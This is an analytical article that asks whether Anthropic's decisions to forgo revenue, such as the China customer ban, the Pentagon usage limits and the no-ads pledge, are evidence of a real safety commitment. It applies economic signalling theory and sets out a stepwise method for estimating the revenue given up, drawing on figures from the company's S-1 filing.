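# Anthropic's revenue-forgoing decisions as evidence of its commitment to safety

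## The company, the accusation and the decisions cited in its defence

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It makes Claude, a family of large language models that people and firms use for writing, research and programming. Seven researchers and engineers from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. They had become disillusioned with OpenAI's approach to AI safety, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times. AI safety here means keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems stop doing what their makers intend. Two of the founders are siblings. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and Daniela Amodei is its president.

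Anthropic's founders thought AI was dangerous and started a company to build it anyway. Reuters, in The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*, called this the central paradox of the company's pitch to investors: Anthropic holds that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, but more powerful AI is more likely to act in unexpected or dangerous ways. People who accept Anthropic's reasoning see a careful company that has to compete to have any influence, while those who reject it see an AI company much like its rivals, with a better story. Both kinds of company would talk the same way, so the debate is now about what Anthropic does, especially the times it turned down money.

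### How Anthropic earns its money

Anthropic sells access to Claude, mostly charging customers by how much they use it. The company calls this "pay-for-intelligence" in its share prospectus and expects it to remain the source of most of its revenue, Financial Express reports. It also sells monthly subscriptions. Some customers connect their own software to Claude, and others use finished products such as Claude Code, which writes computer programs.

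Anthropic gets far more of its revenue from businesses than from individuals. *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025), a Reuters report published by Newsmax, put the business share at about 80%. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none supplied more than 10%. Turning away one customer of that size could cost Anthropic more than turning away thousands of small ones.

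Serving customers is also expensive. Of the $12.65 billion that Anthropic spent on operations in 2025, $7.33 billion went on the computing capacity that trains and runs its models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The company lost $8.06 billion on operations that year. In 2026 it came close to breaking even, with an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its reported net loss of $104 billion over nine months was mostly a non-cash charge of some $94 billion, which arose because Anthropic's rising valuation made its convertible notes and similar instruments worth more, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) explains. When Anthropic refuses a sale, it therefore gives up less profit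 than revenue, because it keeps the computing capacity that the customer would have used and may well sell it to someone else.

### What a public benefit corporation is

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company under Delaware law. Directors of such a company must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. According to Observer, Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

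This gives the directors legal room to pass up revenue for the sake of safety but hardly compels them to. The law leaves the balancing to their judgement, and only shareholders above a minimum stake can sue over how they do it. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that it cannot assure them it will achieve its purpose. The columnist Michael Hiltzik was unimpressed. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, he compared the stated purpose to Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", and recalled that US regulators charged Google with deceiving consumers about privacy within seven years of its own share sale. He concedes that nothing about Anthropic's record follows from Google's, but argues that a statement of good intent in an official document does little to bind a company. He is right about the legal form alone, since many companies could adopt it and go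 on maximising profit.

### The charge of safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting a company as more committed to safety than its conduct warrants. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", a term usually credited to the environmentalist Jay Westerveld, who in 1986 complained about hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake while saving on laundry. An early use in AI is Adam Scholl's "Safetywashing", a 2022 post on the online forum LessWrong. Scholl began with the example of an oil company that spent far more on advertising its small butterfly preserve than on keeping it. Some researchers have since used the word more narrowly, for technical work that makes models more capable but that its promoters describe as progress in safety. The accusation against Anthropic uses the broader meaning and concerns the company as a whole.

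Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, has made that charge. She said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" with which it had marketed itself because it no longer served the company's interests. She saw one of the company's announcements as a strategic move to show that it was "open for business".

Khlaaf also makes a separate complaint, that Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm AI does now. Recorded examples of present harm include fraud schemes, attempts to write malware and a theft of Mexican government data, all with Claude's help. If she is right, Anthropic has the wrong priorities, but it could still be sincere about them. Only her remark about the veneer is an accusation of safety-washing, and an outsider can test it. If Anthropic's concern for safety is marketing, the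 company can be expected to drop it once it costs more than it brings in. Keeping to a safety decision at real expense, with no larger reward in view, would be evidence against her accusation.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the AI companies closely, makes nearly the reverse complaint about the share prospectus. He found Anthropic "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" and trying to sound like a normal company. The safety-washing theory could still explain why Anthropic would play down its sales pitch to the largest audience it has ever had, because investors want different things from customers or recruits. If the company stressed sacrifice to its admirers and played it down to the investors who would pay for it, it would be behaving much as Khlaaf suspects. Or the lawyers may simply have preferred dull language. The prospectus does discuss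 the dangers of AI at length, but such warnings help protect a company from later lawsuits, so they are poor evidence of sincere concern.

Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers over a harsher accusation, that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

On the day the shares began trading, Amodei answered that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. An opportunist could have issued the same statement without sacrificing anything, so the defence rests on what the company has given up. Its defenders repeatedly cite four decisions.

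### The four decisions

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic's defenders cite this decision because being first to market with a chatbot might have been worth a great deal. But the account comes mainly from Anthropic, which described the decision in its March 2023 essay "Core Views on AI Safety". Outsiders can't easily tell how good that early product would have been or how soon the company could have sold it at scale.

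In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-controlled from China and other states that the US government treats as adversaries, wherever those companies operate. Amodei later estimated the cost at several hundred million dollars and offered the decision as proof that the company acts against its short-term interest. Yao Shunyu, a researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind that year, said its hostile language about China was one of his reasons. Other sceptics think the rule has more to do with national-security politics or self-protection against Chinese competitors than with safety.

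Anthropic also restricts what governments may do with Claude. Early in 2026 it refused to drop its limits on the US Defense Department's use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by labelling it a supply chain risk, which bars a supplier from defence systems and contracts. Amodei presents the refusal as a matter of principle. Pentagon officials replied that the armed forces should be free to use a tool they buy for any lawful purpose, and that a contractor has no standing to decide otherwise.

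Anthropic also promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of advertising, shortly after OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's publicity campaign on the subject dishonest. He said that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people, whereas advertising pays for users who cannot afford a subscription. Another objection is that Anthropic had little advertising income to give up, because four-fifths of its revenue comes from businesses. The promise's relevance to safety is also open to question.

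Much of the account of each case comes from Anthropic itself, as does the figure for the revenue it gave up in the Chinese case. That doesn't make any of it false, but the size of the sacrifice needs checking against numbers that Anthropic had stronger reasons to get right.

### What Anthropic has actually earned

Such figures have been public only since October 2026. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator. The usual form for a first sale is the S-1, which contains the prospectus for investors and the company's audited annual accounts. Investors can sue over false statements in it, but usually not over a boast in an interview.

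Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 (Anthropic, 2026), and it filed the public version on 26 October. The revenue and cloud figures below are from the public filing, as Financial Express reports them, and the multiples are calculated by division.

| Period | Revenue | Multiple of the same period a year earlier | Share sold through cloud marketplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
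| 2023 | $41 million | – | 11% |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4 | 32% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 11.9 | 47% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | 14.0 | 48% |

Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November to add third-quarter results. Revenue for the quarter was $16.96 billion, more than in the whole first half, bringing the nine-month total to $33.24 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Anthropic amended the filing again on 10 November to give a price range of $70 to $78 a share. It set the price at $83 on 18 November, began trading the next day and raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The banks' option to sell extra shares brought the total to $93.5 billion, according to finanzen.at's *Prediction* (2026).

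Anthropic's revenue has grown so fast that forgoing the same sum can look like a large sacrifice or a trivial one, depending on which year's revenue it is compared with. An illustrative $400 million is slightly more than the company's entire revenue in 2024, about 9% of its revenue in 2025, and a little over two days' sales in the third quarter of 2026. The fair comparison is with what Anthropic earned, and could expect to earn, when it made the decision.

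### Why the run rates looked so much larger

Before the S-1, the public mostly knew Anthropic's size from its run rate, which is recent revenue multiplied up to a full year. Anthropic multiplies the past 28 days of usage fees by 13, then adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The result reflects how fast the company is earning at one moment, which can differ from the revenue it has earned over a full year.

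A fast-growing company's year-end run rate is far higher than its revenue for the year. Anthropic's run rate was $1 billion at the start of 2025, by its own account in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*, and about $9 billion at the end of that year, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*. Its filed revenue for the year was only $4.59 billion, but growth can explain the gap without either figure being false. If the run rate had climbed in a straight line from $1 billion to $9 billion, the year's revenue would have been $5 billion. If it had grown by the same percentage every month, revenue would have been about $3.6 billion. The filed figure falls between these two estimates, so the run rates reported for 2025 look roughly right.

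The press figures for 2026 conflict, so they need more care. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* records that Anthropic reported a run rate of about $71 billion at 30 September and $81 billion a month later. Four times the third quarter's revenue is $68 billion, which is consistent with the September figure. But in the weeks before the filing, Financial Express' *Anthropic’s annualised revenue tops $100 billion ahead of possible November IPO* had relayed a New York Times report that put the rate above $100 billion. The Free Press Journal cited investors who expected revenue of $100 billion to $120 billion for 2026 as a whole. Anthropic would have to earn about four times as much in the fourth quarter as in the third to reach even the bottom of that range, so someone had probably mistaken a run rate for revenue.

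Even the filed revenue may overstate what reaches Anthropic. According to Mint's *Anthropic says it is profitable*, the company has historically counted the full price of sales through its cloud partners as its own revenue, although the partners keep part of the money. Nearly half of its sales now go through cloud marketplaces. If a refused customer would have bought Claude that way, a partner would have kept some of the revenue that Anthropic gave up.

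## When giving up money is informative

Even an exact figure for the revenue Anthropic has given up would not show whether a company with no interest in safety would have given up just as much. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s in signalling theory. One party knows its own character, the other has to judge it from outside, and the first wants a favourable judgement whether or not it deserves one.

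Here the informed side is an AI company, which can be one of two types. A committed company would give up profit for safety, while an opportunist company wants only the benefits of appearing committed. Customers, recruits and regulators can't see which type a company is, so they have to judge by what it says and does.

### How much words can convey

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or by going back on. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) examines how much a sensible listener can learn from it. In the paper's model, a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. If their interests differ, the sender never reports exactly what it knows, but in effect gives only a range in which the truth lies.

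Suppose an AI model's safety is scored from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely beforehand. The maker knows the score and always wants the public to estimate it 10 points too high. In the textbook version of the cheap-talk model, each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the public's estimate and the estimate that side wants. The maker can then credibly convey, at most, whether the score is above or below 30. A claim of exactly 72 isn't credible, because a maker with a score of 62 would make it too. If the maker wants the estimate to be 25 points too high, its claims convey no information about the score. Choongkien's *Cheap talk (a formal model)* explains that the ranges the maker can credibly convey get narrower as the two sides' interests converge, until the maker reveals the exact score.

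A company that sells AI gains whenever the public thinks it is careful, so its general claims to be careful are nearly useless as evidence. Rosenstock (2023) argues similarly in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that the ethical principles AI developers publish would signal ethical intent only if the developers reliably behaved as promised.

### Why a large cost is not enough

Actions can be more convincing than words, but expense alone doesn't make them so. They must also be harder for people who lack the quality they are meant to show. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models an employer who cannot tell good workers from bad ones before hiring. Bad workers produce 1 and good workers produce 2. Education teaches them nothing useful, but the fees and effort needed for *y* units of it total *y* for a bad worker and only *y*/2 for a good one. The employer pays 2 to anyone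 with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else.

Reaching the threshold *y\** raises a worker's wage by 1, but costs a less productive worker *y\** and a more productive worker *y\**/2. If *y\** is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers gain by reaching it. The threshold then separates the two groups perfectly, which confirms the employer's guess about which workers are more productive.

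If education costs both kinds of worker the same, they make the same choice at every threshold. Spence also describes a case in which the employer assumes that uneducated workers are unproductive and that educated workers are a mix of both kinds. If education costs little enough, both kinds get it to avoid looking unproductive, and it becomes one of what Spence calls "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". A published safety policy could become such a prerequisite once every AI company has one.

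The same arithmetic applies to a company that gives up money. Suppose being believed is worth 100, in extra customers, easier recruitment and gentler regulation, and a certain sacrifice costs a committed company 80 and an opportunist 120. The committed company makes the sacrifice because it comes out 20 ahead, and the opportunist doesn't because it would end up 20 behind, so the two types separate. If the opportunist's cost is only 90, the opportunist comes out 10 ahead and both types make the sacrifice. They pool, so observers can't tell from the sacrifice which type a company is, even though it costs the opportunist more.

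The types can also differ in how much they gain from being believed. The table adds three cases of that kind.

| Worth of being believed: committed / opportunist | Cost of the act: committed / opportunist | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 | 80 / 120 | Only the committed company |
| 100 / 100 | 80 / 90 | Both |
| 100 / 60 | 80 / 80 | Only the committed company |
| 100 / 150 | 80 / 120 | Both |
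| 100 / 150 | 110 / 120 | Only the opportunist |

An opportunist could well gain more from looking trustworthy than a sincere company would. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes this argument about states, in discussing how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A restrained state and an aggressive one both want to avoid a preventive attack, but the aggressive state also gains the chance to dominate everyone afterwards, so it will give up more to look harmless. Similarly, light regulation is worth more to an AI company that plans to exploit it than to one that would be careful anyway. This is the case in the last row of the table, where the sacrifice is evidence against the company that makes it.

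The size of a sacrifice still matters in one way, because only a committed company will give up more money than an opportunist could hope to earn back from being believed. A smaller sacrifice can therefore be better evidence than a large one, if it exceeds the value of the reputation it buys and the large one doesn't.

A committed company may also have no sacrifice available that is both large enough to be convincing and small enough to bear. In Spence's example, if workers can buy only one or three units of education, good workers can't distinguish themselves, because one unit is too few and three cost more than they gain. Rosenstock describes a similar problem in AI, where developers can send signals that require little sacrifice without changing their behaviour, while signals that require a large one may put them out of the race. So if a company hasn't made a convincing sacrifice, that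 is only weak evidence of opportunism.

### What a wary audience would believe

These calculations treat the reward as fixed, as if the audience would believe any company that made the sacrifice. An audience that knew the costs would be more careful. Suppose the reward is 100 if the audience is certain that the company is committed to safety, and proportionately less if it is less sure, and that the audience initially thinks this is 50% likely. If both types of company make the sacrifice, at costs of 80 and 90, the audience learns nothing and stays at 50%. Each company then earns only 50, which is less than either one paid.

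Most opportunists would then stop making the sacrifice, until only about one in nine still did. At that point the audience is 90% sure that any company making the sacrifice is committed to safety, so the sacrifice is worth 90 and an opportunist just breaks even. A well-informed audience can therefore learn a good deal even when the two types of company face similar costs.

An audience learns much less from a sacrifice by a company it already trusts. If the audience starts out 95% sure that the company is committed to safety, both committed and uncommitted companies will make the sacrifice, because holding back would reveal a lack of commitment. The sacrifice is worth 95 to each type and costs one 80 and the other 90. Since both types act the same way, the audience's belief stays at 95%, however many sacrifices of this kind follow.

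After hiring, Spence's employer also finds out how productive each worker is and corrects any mistaken beliefs. By contrast, the public may never see whether an AI company would choose safety when it matters most, or may see it only when that decision arrives, so a wrong belief about the company can last until then.

### Why a committed company might lose less

The worked example assumed, without explanation, that the committed company had a lower cost. A committed company and an opportunist lose the same sales when they turn away the same customer. But Spence counts psychological costs along with money, so a company whose leaders would regret a harmful sale loses less by refusing it. A committed company also saves money by holding back a risky product, because it would have spent heavily on monitoring that product after release, and an opportunist would not have.

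A company that has hired people who care about safety may lose some of them if it takes money they object to. Refusing the money saves the cost of replacing them, a saving that an opportunist with less scrupulous employees would not get. A committed company may also use a withheld model for safety research, which an opportunist would not value.

Outsiders can check few of these differences. They can estimate forgone revenue, but that is the part of the cost most likely to be the same whether or not the company is committed to safety. Net cost is the profit lost after allowing for expenses avoided, capacity resold and benefits gained. It is closer to what matters in the theory, but harder for outsiders to estimate.

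Costs can also differ between companies for reasons unrelated to commitment. Leaving a market costs little for a company with few customers there, whatever its motives. Such a decision therefore separates companies with little business in the market from companies with a lot, and an observer would be wrong to interpret it as a difference in conscience.

### From costs to probabilities

Real companies vary within each type, and nobody knows their costs exactly, so it is often easier to estimate what share of each type would have made the same decision. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives the probability that the company is of each type.

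In a group of 100 companies committed to safety and 100 opportunists, a company picked at random has a 50% chance of being committed. If 90 of the committed companies and 60 of the opportunists would make a certain sacrifice, then 90 of the 150 companies that make it are committed, so seeing a company make it raises that chance to 60%. If only 10 of the opportunists would make it, then 90 of 100 are committed, and the chance rises to 90%. Anthropic's admirers seldom discuss how opportunists would behave, but that accounts for the whole difference between the two cases, since the committed companies behave the same way in both.

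Two people can agree about what a decision shows and still disagree about the company, because they started with different views of it. A sceptic who begins with 20% confidence that Anthropic is committed to safety moves to about 27% on the weaker evidence and 69% on the stronger.

Failing to make a sacrifice that most companies would make can reveal more than making it. In the weaker case, 10 committed companies and 40 opportunists decline to make the sacrifice, so the estimated probability that a company is committed falls from 50% to 20% if it declines. Declining can therefore seriously damage a company's reputation, even though making the sacrifice would do little to improve it.

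Several sacrifices count as separate evidence only if they are independent. Four acts of the weaker kind would raise belief that a company is committed from 50% to about 84% if each opportunist decided on each act separately. But suppose the same 90 committed companies and the same 60 opportunists would perform all four, because the opportunists have decided to build a reputation for safety. Belief then rises to 60% after the first act, and the other three add nothing.

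### Paying now and paying for a broken promise

In the cases so far, the company gave up money when it acted. Promises work differently, a distinction that comes from the study of war. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make other states believe them. They can sink costs by paying up front, for example by mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by creating a later penalty for breaking their word, such as the anger of voters at home. *International Institutions* (Martin, 2010) credits Fearon with clearing up a confusion between signalling, which conveys what a state already wants, and commitment, which changes what it will find worth doing.

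Leaders never bluff in Fearon's models, but real actions rarely fit just one of his categories of signal. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) pointed out that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens and also improves the chance of winning a war. Bluffing became possible once his model included both effects. An AI company that publicly refuses a contract also combines two effects, since it loses the sale now and will look foolish if it changes its mind.

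Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's distinction rests on two separate matters: when the sender incurs the cost, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining them gives four kinds of signal. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

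| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | CSET's examples in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, often repeatedly | None | Sustained verification of AI systems; tools to account for chips in data centres |
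| Reducible costs | At once | The sender can recover some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

CSET's "Decoding Intentions" classifies the delayed release of Claude as an installment cost. The classification is useful for asking when a company pays, but it fits awkwardly with the report's general definition of costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price "if they back down". A sunk cost, for example, is lost whether or not the sender backs down. Spence defines cost as what the sender pays to send the signal. A company that quietly withholds a product pays in Spence's sense, but it can release the product next week without penalty. Publishing a promise is free in Spence's sense but may be expensive in CSET's, because the company may pay a price for breaking it.

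Either sort of cost can distinguish a committed company from an opportunist if it falls more heavily on the opportunist. Suppose breaking a promise brings a penalty of 200. A committed company that sees a 10% chance of wanting to break the promise expects to lose 20, while an opportunist that sees a 60% chance expects to lose 120. If being believed is still worth 100, only the committed company makes the promise. With a penalty of 100, the expected losses fall to 10 and 60, so both companies make it.

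Someone also has to be willing to impose the penalty for breaking a commitment. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States gained by it. Customers and investors may also be unwilling to punish an AI company for dropping a restriction if they would profit from the change. Staff, regulators or a contract might hold the company to its commitment more reliably.

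A signal can be convincing even if an honest sender loses nothing by sending it, as long as a dishonest sender would. Yoder (2026) makes this point about states in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. For example, a promise can be convincing if there is a heavy penalty for breaking it, yet someone who means to keep it loses nothing by making it. Critics therefore cannot show that a decision was uninformative just by showing that Anthropic came out ahead, and defenders cannot prove sincerity by adding up the losses. Yoder warns, however, that states trying to prove peaceful intentions seldom have signals like this. Disarming, for instance, leaves a peaceful state more exposed to everyone else.

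People seem to respond to the size of a cost. Quek asked 1,707 American adults about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory, and varied the kind and size of the cost it took on. For three of the four kinds, a small cost made the threat no more believable than no cost, while a large cost made it much more believable. The fourth kind, reducible costs, made the threat more believable at every level. The dispute was invented and the countries were unnamed, so the exact pattern may not carry over to companies. The experiments also measured only what people believed, and participants had no way to find out whether they were right. If the public treats a large sum as proof of commitment, an opportunistic company has a strong incentive to cite one.

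### Imitating a good reputation

Spence deliberately left out people who return to the market often enough to build a reputation. A job applicant sends a signal only a few times in a career, but an AI company makes visible decisions every month and expects to keep selling for years. Even an opportunistic company therefore has another reason to behave well, which is to protect its reputation.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson's 1982 paper *Reputation and Imperfect Information* models a chain of shops that faces a series of potential rivals, one town after another. A price war costs the chain more than sharing the town would, so an ordinary chain would rather share. But the rivals can't rule out that this chain prefers to fight. An ordinary chain therefore has reason to fight the early rivals, because doing so maintains that suspicion and deters later rivals.

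This works even when rivals have very little suspicion. Suppose that a rival would gain as much from entering peacefully as it would lose in a price war. The last rival stays out only if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 2 chance that the chain is a true fighter. With ten rivals still to come, a chance just above 1 in 1,024 is enough to keep the next one out. The pretence breaks down towards the end, when too few rivals are left to make a fight worth the money.

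If the taste for fighting is replaced with a concern for safety, the model describes an opportunist AI company with a long future. The company makes sacrifices as long as they protect the sales it hopes for later, and during that time observers can't distinguish it from a committed company. Yoder finds the same pattern among states that are growing stronger. A hostile state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, because others can punish it and because their trust helps it grow. This is why American observers found China's cooperative behaviour in the early 2000s hard to interpret. It was equally consistent with a peaceful China and with a hostile one waiting until it was stronger.

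A small AI company depends on the goodwill of researchers, customers and regulators. If it later becomes powerful enough to do without that goodwill, its early restraint may be a poor guide to how it will behave. Patell and Guest add that the sender of a signal can itself change, because new people take over or the existing ones come to want different things. A company that was sincere when it turned down money could therefore act differently when more is at stake.

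Sceptics push this argument too far if they count every good deed as preparation for a future betrayal, because then no conduct could show commitment and the accusation can't be tested. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a chain store that fights new entrants only to protect its reputation eventually stops. An opportunist gives up the pretence when the immediate gain exceeds what its reputation can still earn, so the decisions that deserve the most attention are those made when a lot of money was available at once and the company had little more to gain from its reputation. Until then, an opportunist's good conduct still has some value, since a customer who needs a careful supplier for three years may not mind much why the supplier is careful.

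### Selective disclosure

A company can also mislead people without lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the formal study of this to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot falsify it. Such rules can lead to full disclosure. The seller of the best product proves its quality, so buyers think less of every seller who stays silent. The next-best seller then has reason to disclose too, and so on, until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing.

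That chain of reasoning works only if buyers know what the seller could have disclosed. Buyers know that a used car has a mileage, so they are suspicious when the seller leaves it out. The public has no list of the times an AI company had to choose between revenue and safety, so when the company took the money and said nothing, the omission does not stand out.

Economists who study greenwashing have focused on selective disclosure. Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell's 2011 paper *Greenwash* models a firm that can publish its good environmental results and keep quiet about the bad ones, while an activist may audit it and penalise a one-sided account. In the model, stronger pressure from the activist reduces greenwashing but also leads some firms to disclose less overall. So a company that publishes nothing about its sacrifices may be hiding a bad record, or may be avoiding the penalty for a one-sided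 account.

Suppose two companies have each faced ten choices between revenue and safety. One is committed to safety and chose it eight times, while the other is opportunistic and chose it four times, when doing so was cheap or popular. Each can publish a true list of four sacrifices, and a reader who sees only that list cannot tell which company is committed.

If an outsider picks four of the ten decisions at random, the chance that all four are sacrifices is 1 in 3 for the committed company and 1 in 210 for the opportunist. If all four are sacrifices, an outsider who began 50% confident that the company is committed should become nearly 99% confident. Anthropic's defenders also cite four decisions, but nobody picked them at random.

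### Six questions for each decision

The theory leaves an observer with six things to ask about any sacrifice.

1. Was another choice open? A company that could not have made the sale, because of the law or a shortage of computing capacity, gave nothing up by declining it.

2. What net cost did the company expect at the time? Later events can make a cheap decision look heroic or an expensive one look shrewd.

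3. Would an opportunist have done the same? This needs a guess about the reputation gained as well as the money lost, and rivals facing a similar choice are often the best evidence available.

4. Could outsiders verify it? If the only account comes from the company, the claim to have made a sacrifice may itself be cheap talk.

5. Can the company reverse it? Money already lost stays lost, but the company may be able to reopen a closed market or drop a restriction as soon as its position changes. The penalty for doing so, and who would impose it, then matter more than the wording of the promise.

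6. Is it about safety or about something else? Yoder notes that China's claims in the South China Sea could reflect national identity, natural resources or a wish to control trade routes, and that the United States has reason to worry much more about some of these than others. A company can likewise turn down money out of patriotism, commercial focus or dislike of a competitor. The sacrifice may be perfectly real and still say little about how the company would handle a dangerous model.

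## How to estimate revenue that was never earned

An estimate of forgone revenue compares what a company earned with what it would have earned had it decided otherwise. Nobody can observe the second amount, so every estimate rests on assumptions, which the people who quote it seldom list. Estimating in a fixed order makes these assumptions explicit. The example here is a hypothetical AI company that refuses a contract worth $300 million a year.

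### From the headline figure to the profit lost

The first step is to state what the company would have done otherwise. In the example, it could have signed the contract as offered, signed it with extra monitoring, or sold the customer a weaker model, and each choice would have earned a different amount. The alternative used here is signing the contract as offered. If a company delays a product, the alternative is releasing it on a particular date, and sales that only move to a later month aren't lost.

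The next step is to estimate the sales that the alternative would have brought. A fixed-price contract gives a figure, but The Indian Express reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who paid according to use, so an outsider has to guess how much a refused customer would have used. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as the same group had a year earlier, even after counting those who cut back or left. At that rate, a customer worth $10 million when Anthropic refused it would have been worth $90 million a year later. Prices were falling at the same time. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026.

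A company may also collect some of the money it claims to refuse. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. It keeps earning from such customers while it investigates them. Payments from any banned customer in this group have to be subtracted from the estimated loss.

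The next step is to subtract the cost of serving the customer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the S-1 that Anthropic kept 12% of its revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2025 and 85% a year later. At those average margins, a $300 million contract would have contributed $36 million in the earlier period and $255 million in the later one. Partner fees and marketing would reduce both amounts. The invented contract has a 50% margin, so it would have cost $150 million to serve and left $150 million in profit.

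The next step is to find out what happened to the computing capacity that the customer would have used. A company with more willing buyers than chips can sell that capacity to someone else. If it resells 80% at the same price, for $240 million, it loses $60 million in revenue and, at a 50% margin, $30 million in profit, which is a tenth of the headline figure. These resales offset the loss only if the company would otherwise have turned the new buyers away. If it had room for everyone, it could have served both them and the refused customer.

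The next step is to subtract from that cost only the gains that the decision caused. If the refusal makes the company more attractive to researchers and saves it $10 million in recruitment, the net cost falls from $30 million to $20 million. New customers attracted by the refusal are worth less than usual during a chip shortage, because the company has few spare chips to serve them.

The final step is to express the revenue lost per year as a share of annual revenue at the date of the decision. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.38 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Lost revenue of $60 million is about 1.1% of a year's revenue at that pace, but less than 0.1% at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. Profit would be a poor basis for comparison because Anthropic lost money on its operations in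 2025.

### The evidence that Anthropic was short of capacity

Reselling capacity can replace most of the revenue Anthropic appears to give up, so it matters whether other buyers were waiting. Anthropic wrote in its S-1, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute" (computing capacity). Companies like to tell investors that they can't keep up with demand, so this statement proves little by itself, and Anthropic's actions in 2025 and 2026 are better evidence.

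As early as January 2025, Amodei said at Davos that a surge of users over the previous three months had pushed Anthropic's resources to the limit, according to Ferra.ru's *Вычислительные мощности не справляются со спросом на ИИ* (2025). Claude Code then became popular, and the company lacked the capacity to meet demand. It had to limit free use of its products and raise some prices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*.

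By spring 2026 the shortage was driving customers away. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says Anthropic's service for software developers was available 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to 8 April. That is nearly 23 hours of downtime, whereas the usual cloud standard of 99.99% allows about 13 minutes. David Hsu, founder of the software platform Retool, preferred Anthropic's model but moved to OpenAI because of the outages.

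In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic also spent $5.0 billion, nearly 30% of its revenue, on computing under short-term commitments. It told investors that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. A company with plenty of idle chips would have had little reason to pay such prices. Anthropic also could not easily end the shortage by buying more capacity, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of its computing and also compete with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports the company's warning that these suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs".

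Usage limits are weaker evidence because they don't establish a capacity shortage on their own. By April 2025, customers were complaining about limits on their use of Claude through Amazon's cloud service. An Amazon spokesperson denied that a lack of capacity was the cause and described the limits as a standard way to ensure fair access, according to The Decoder's *AWS reportedly faces customer frustration over Anthropic usage limits*.

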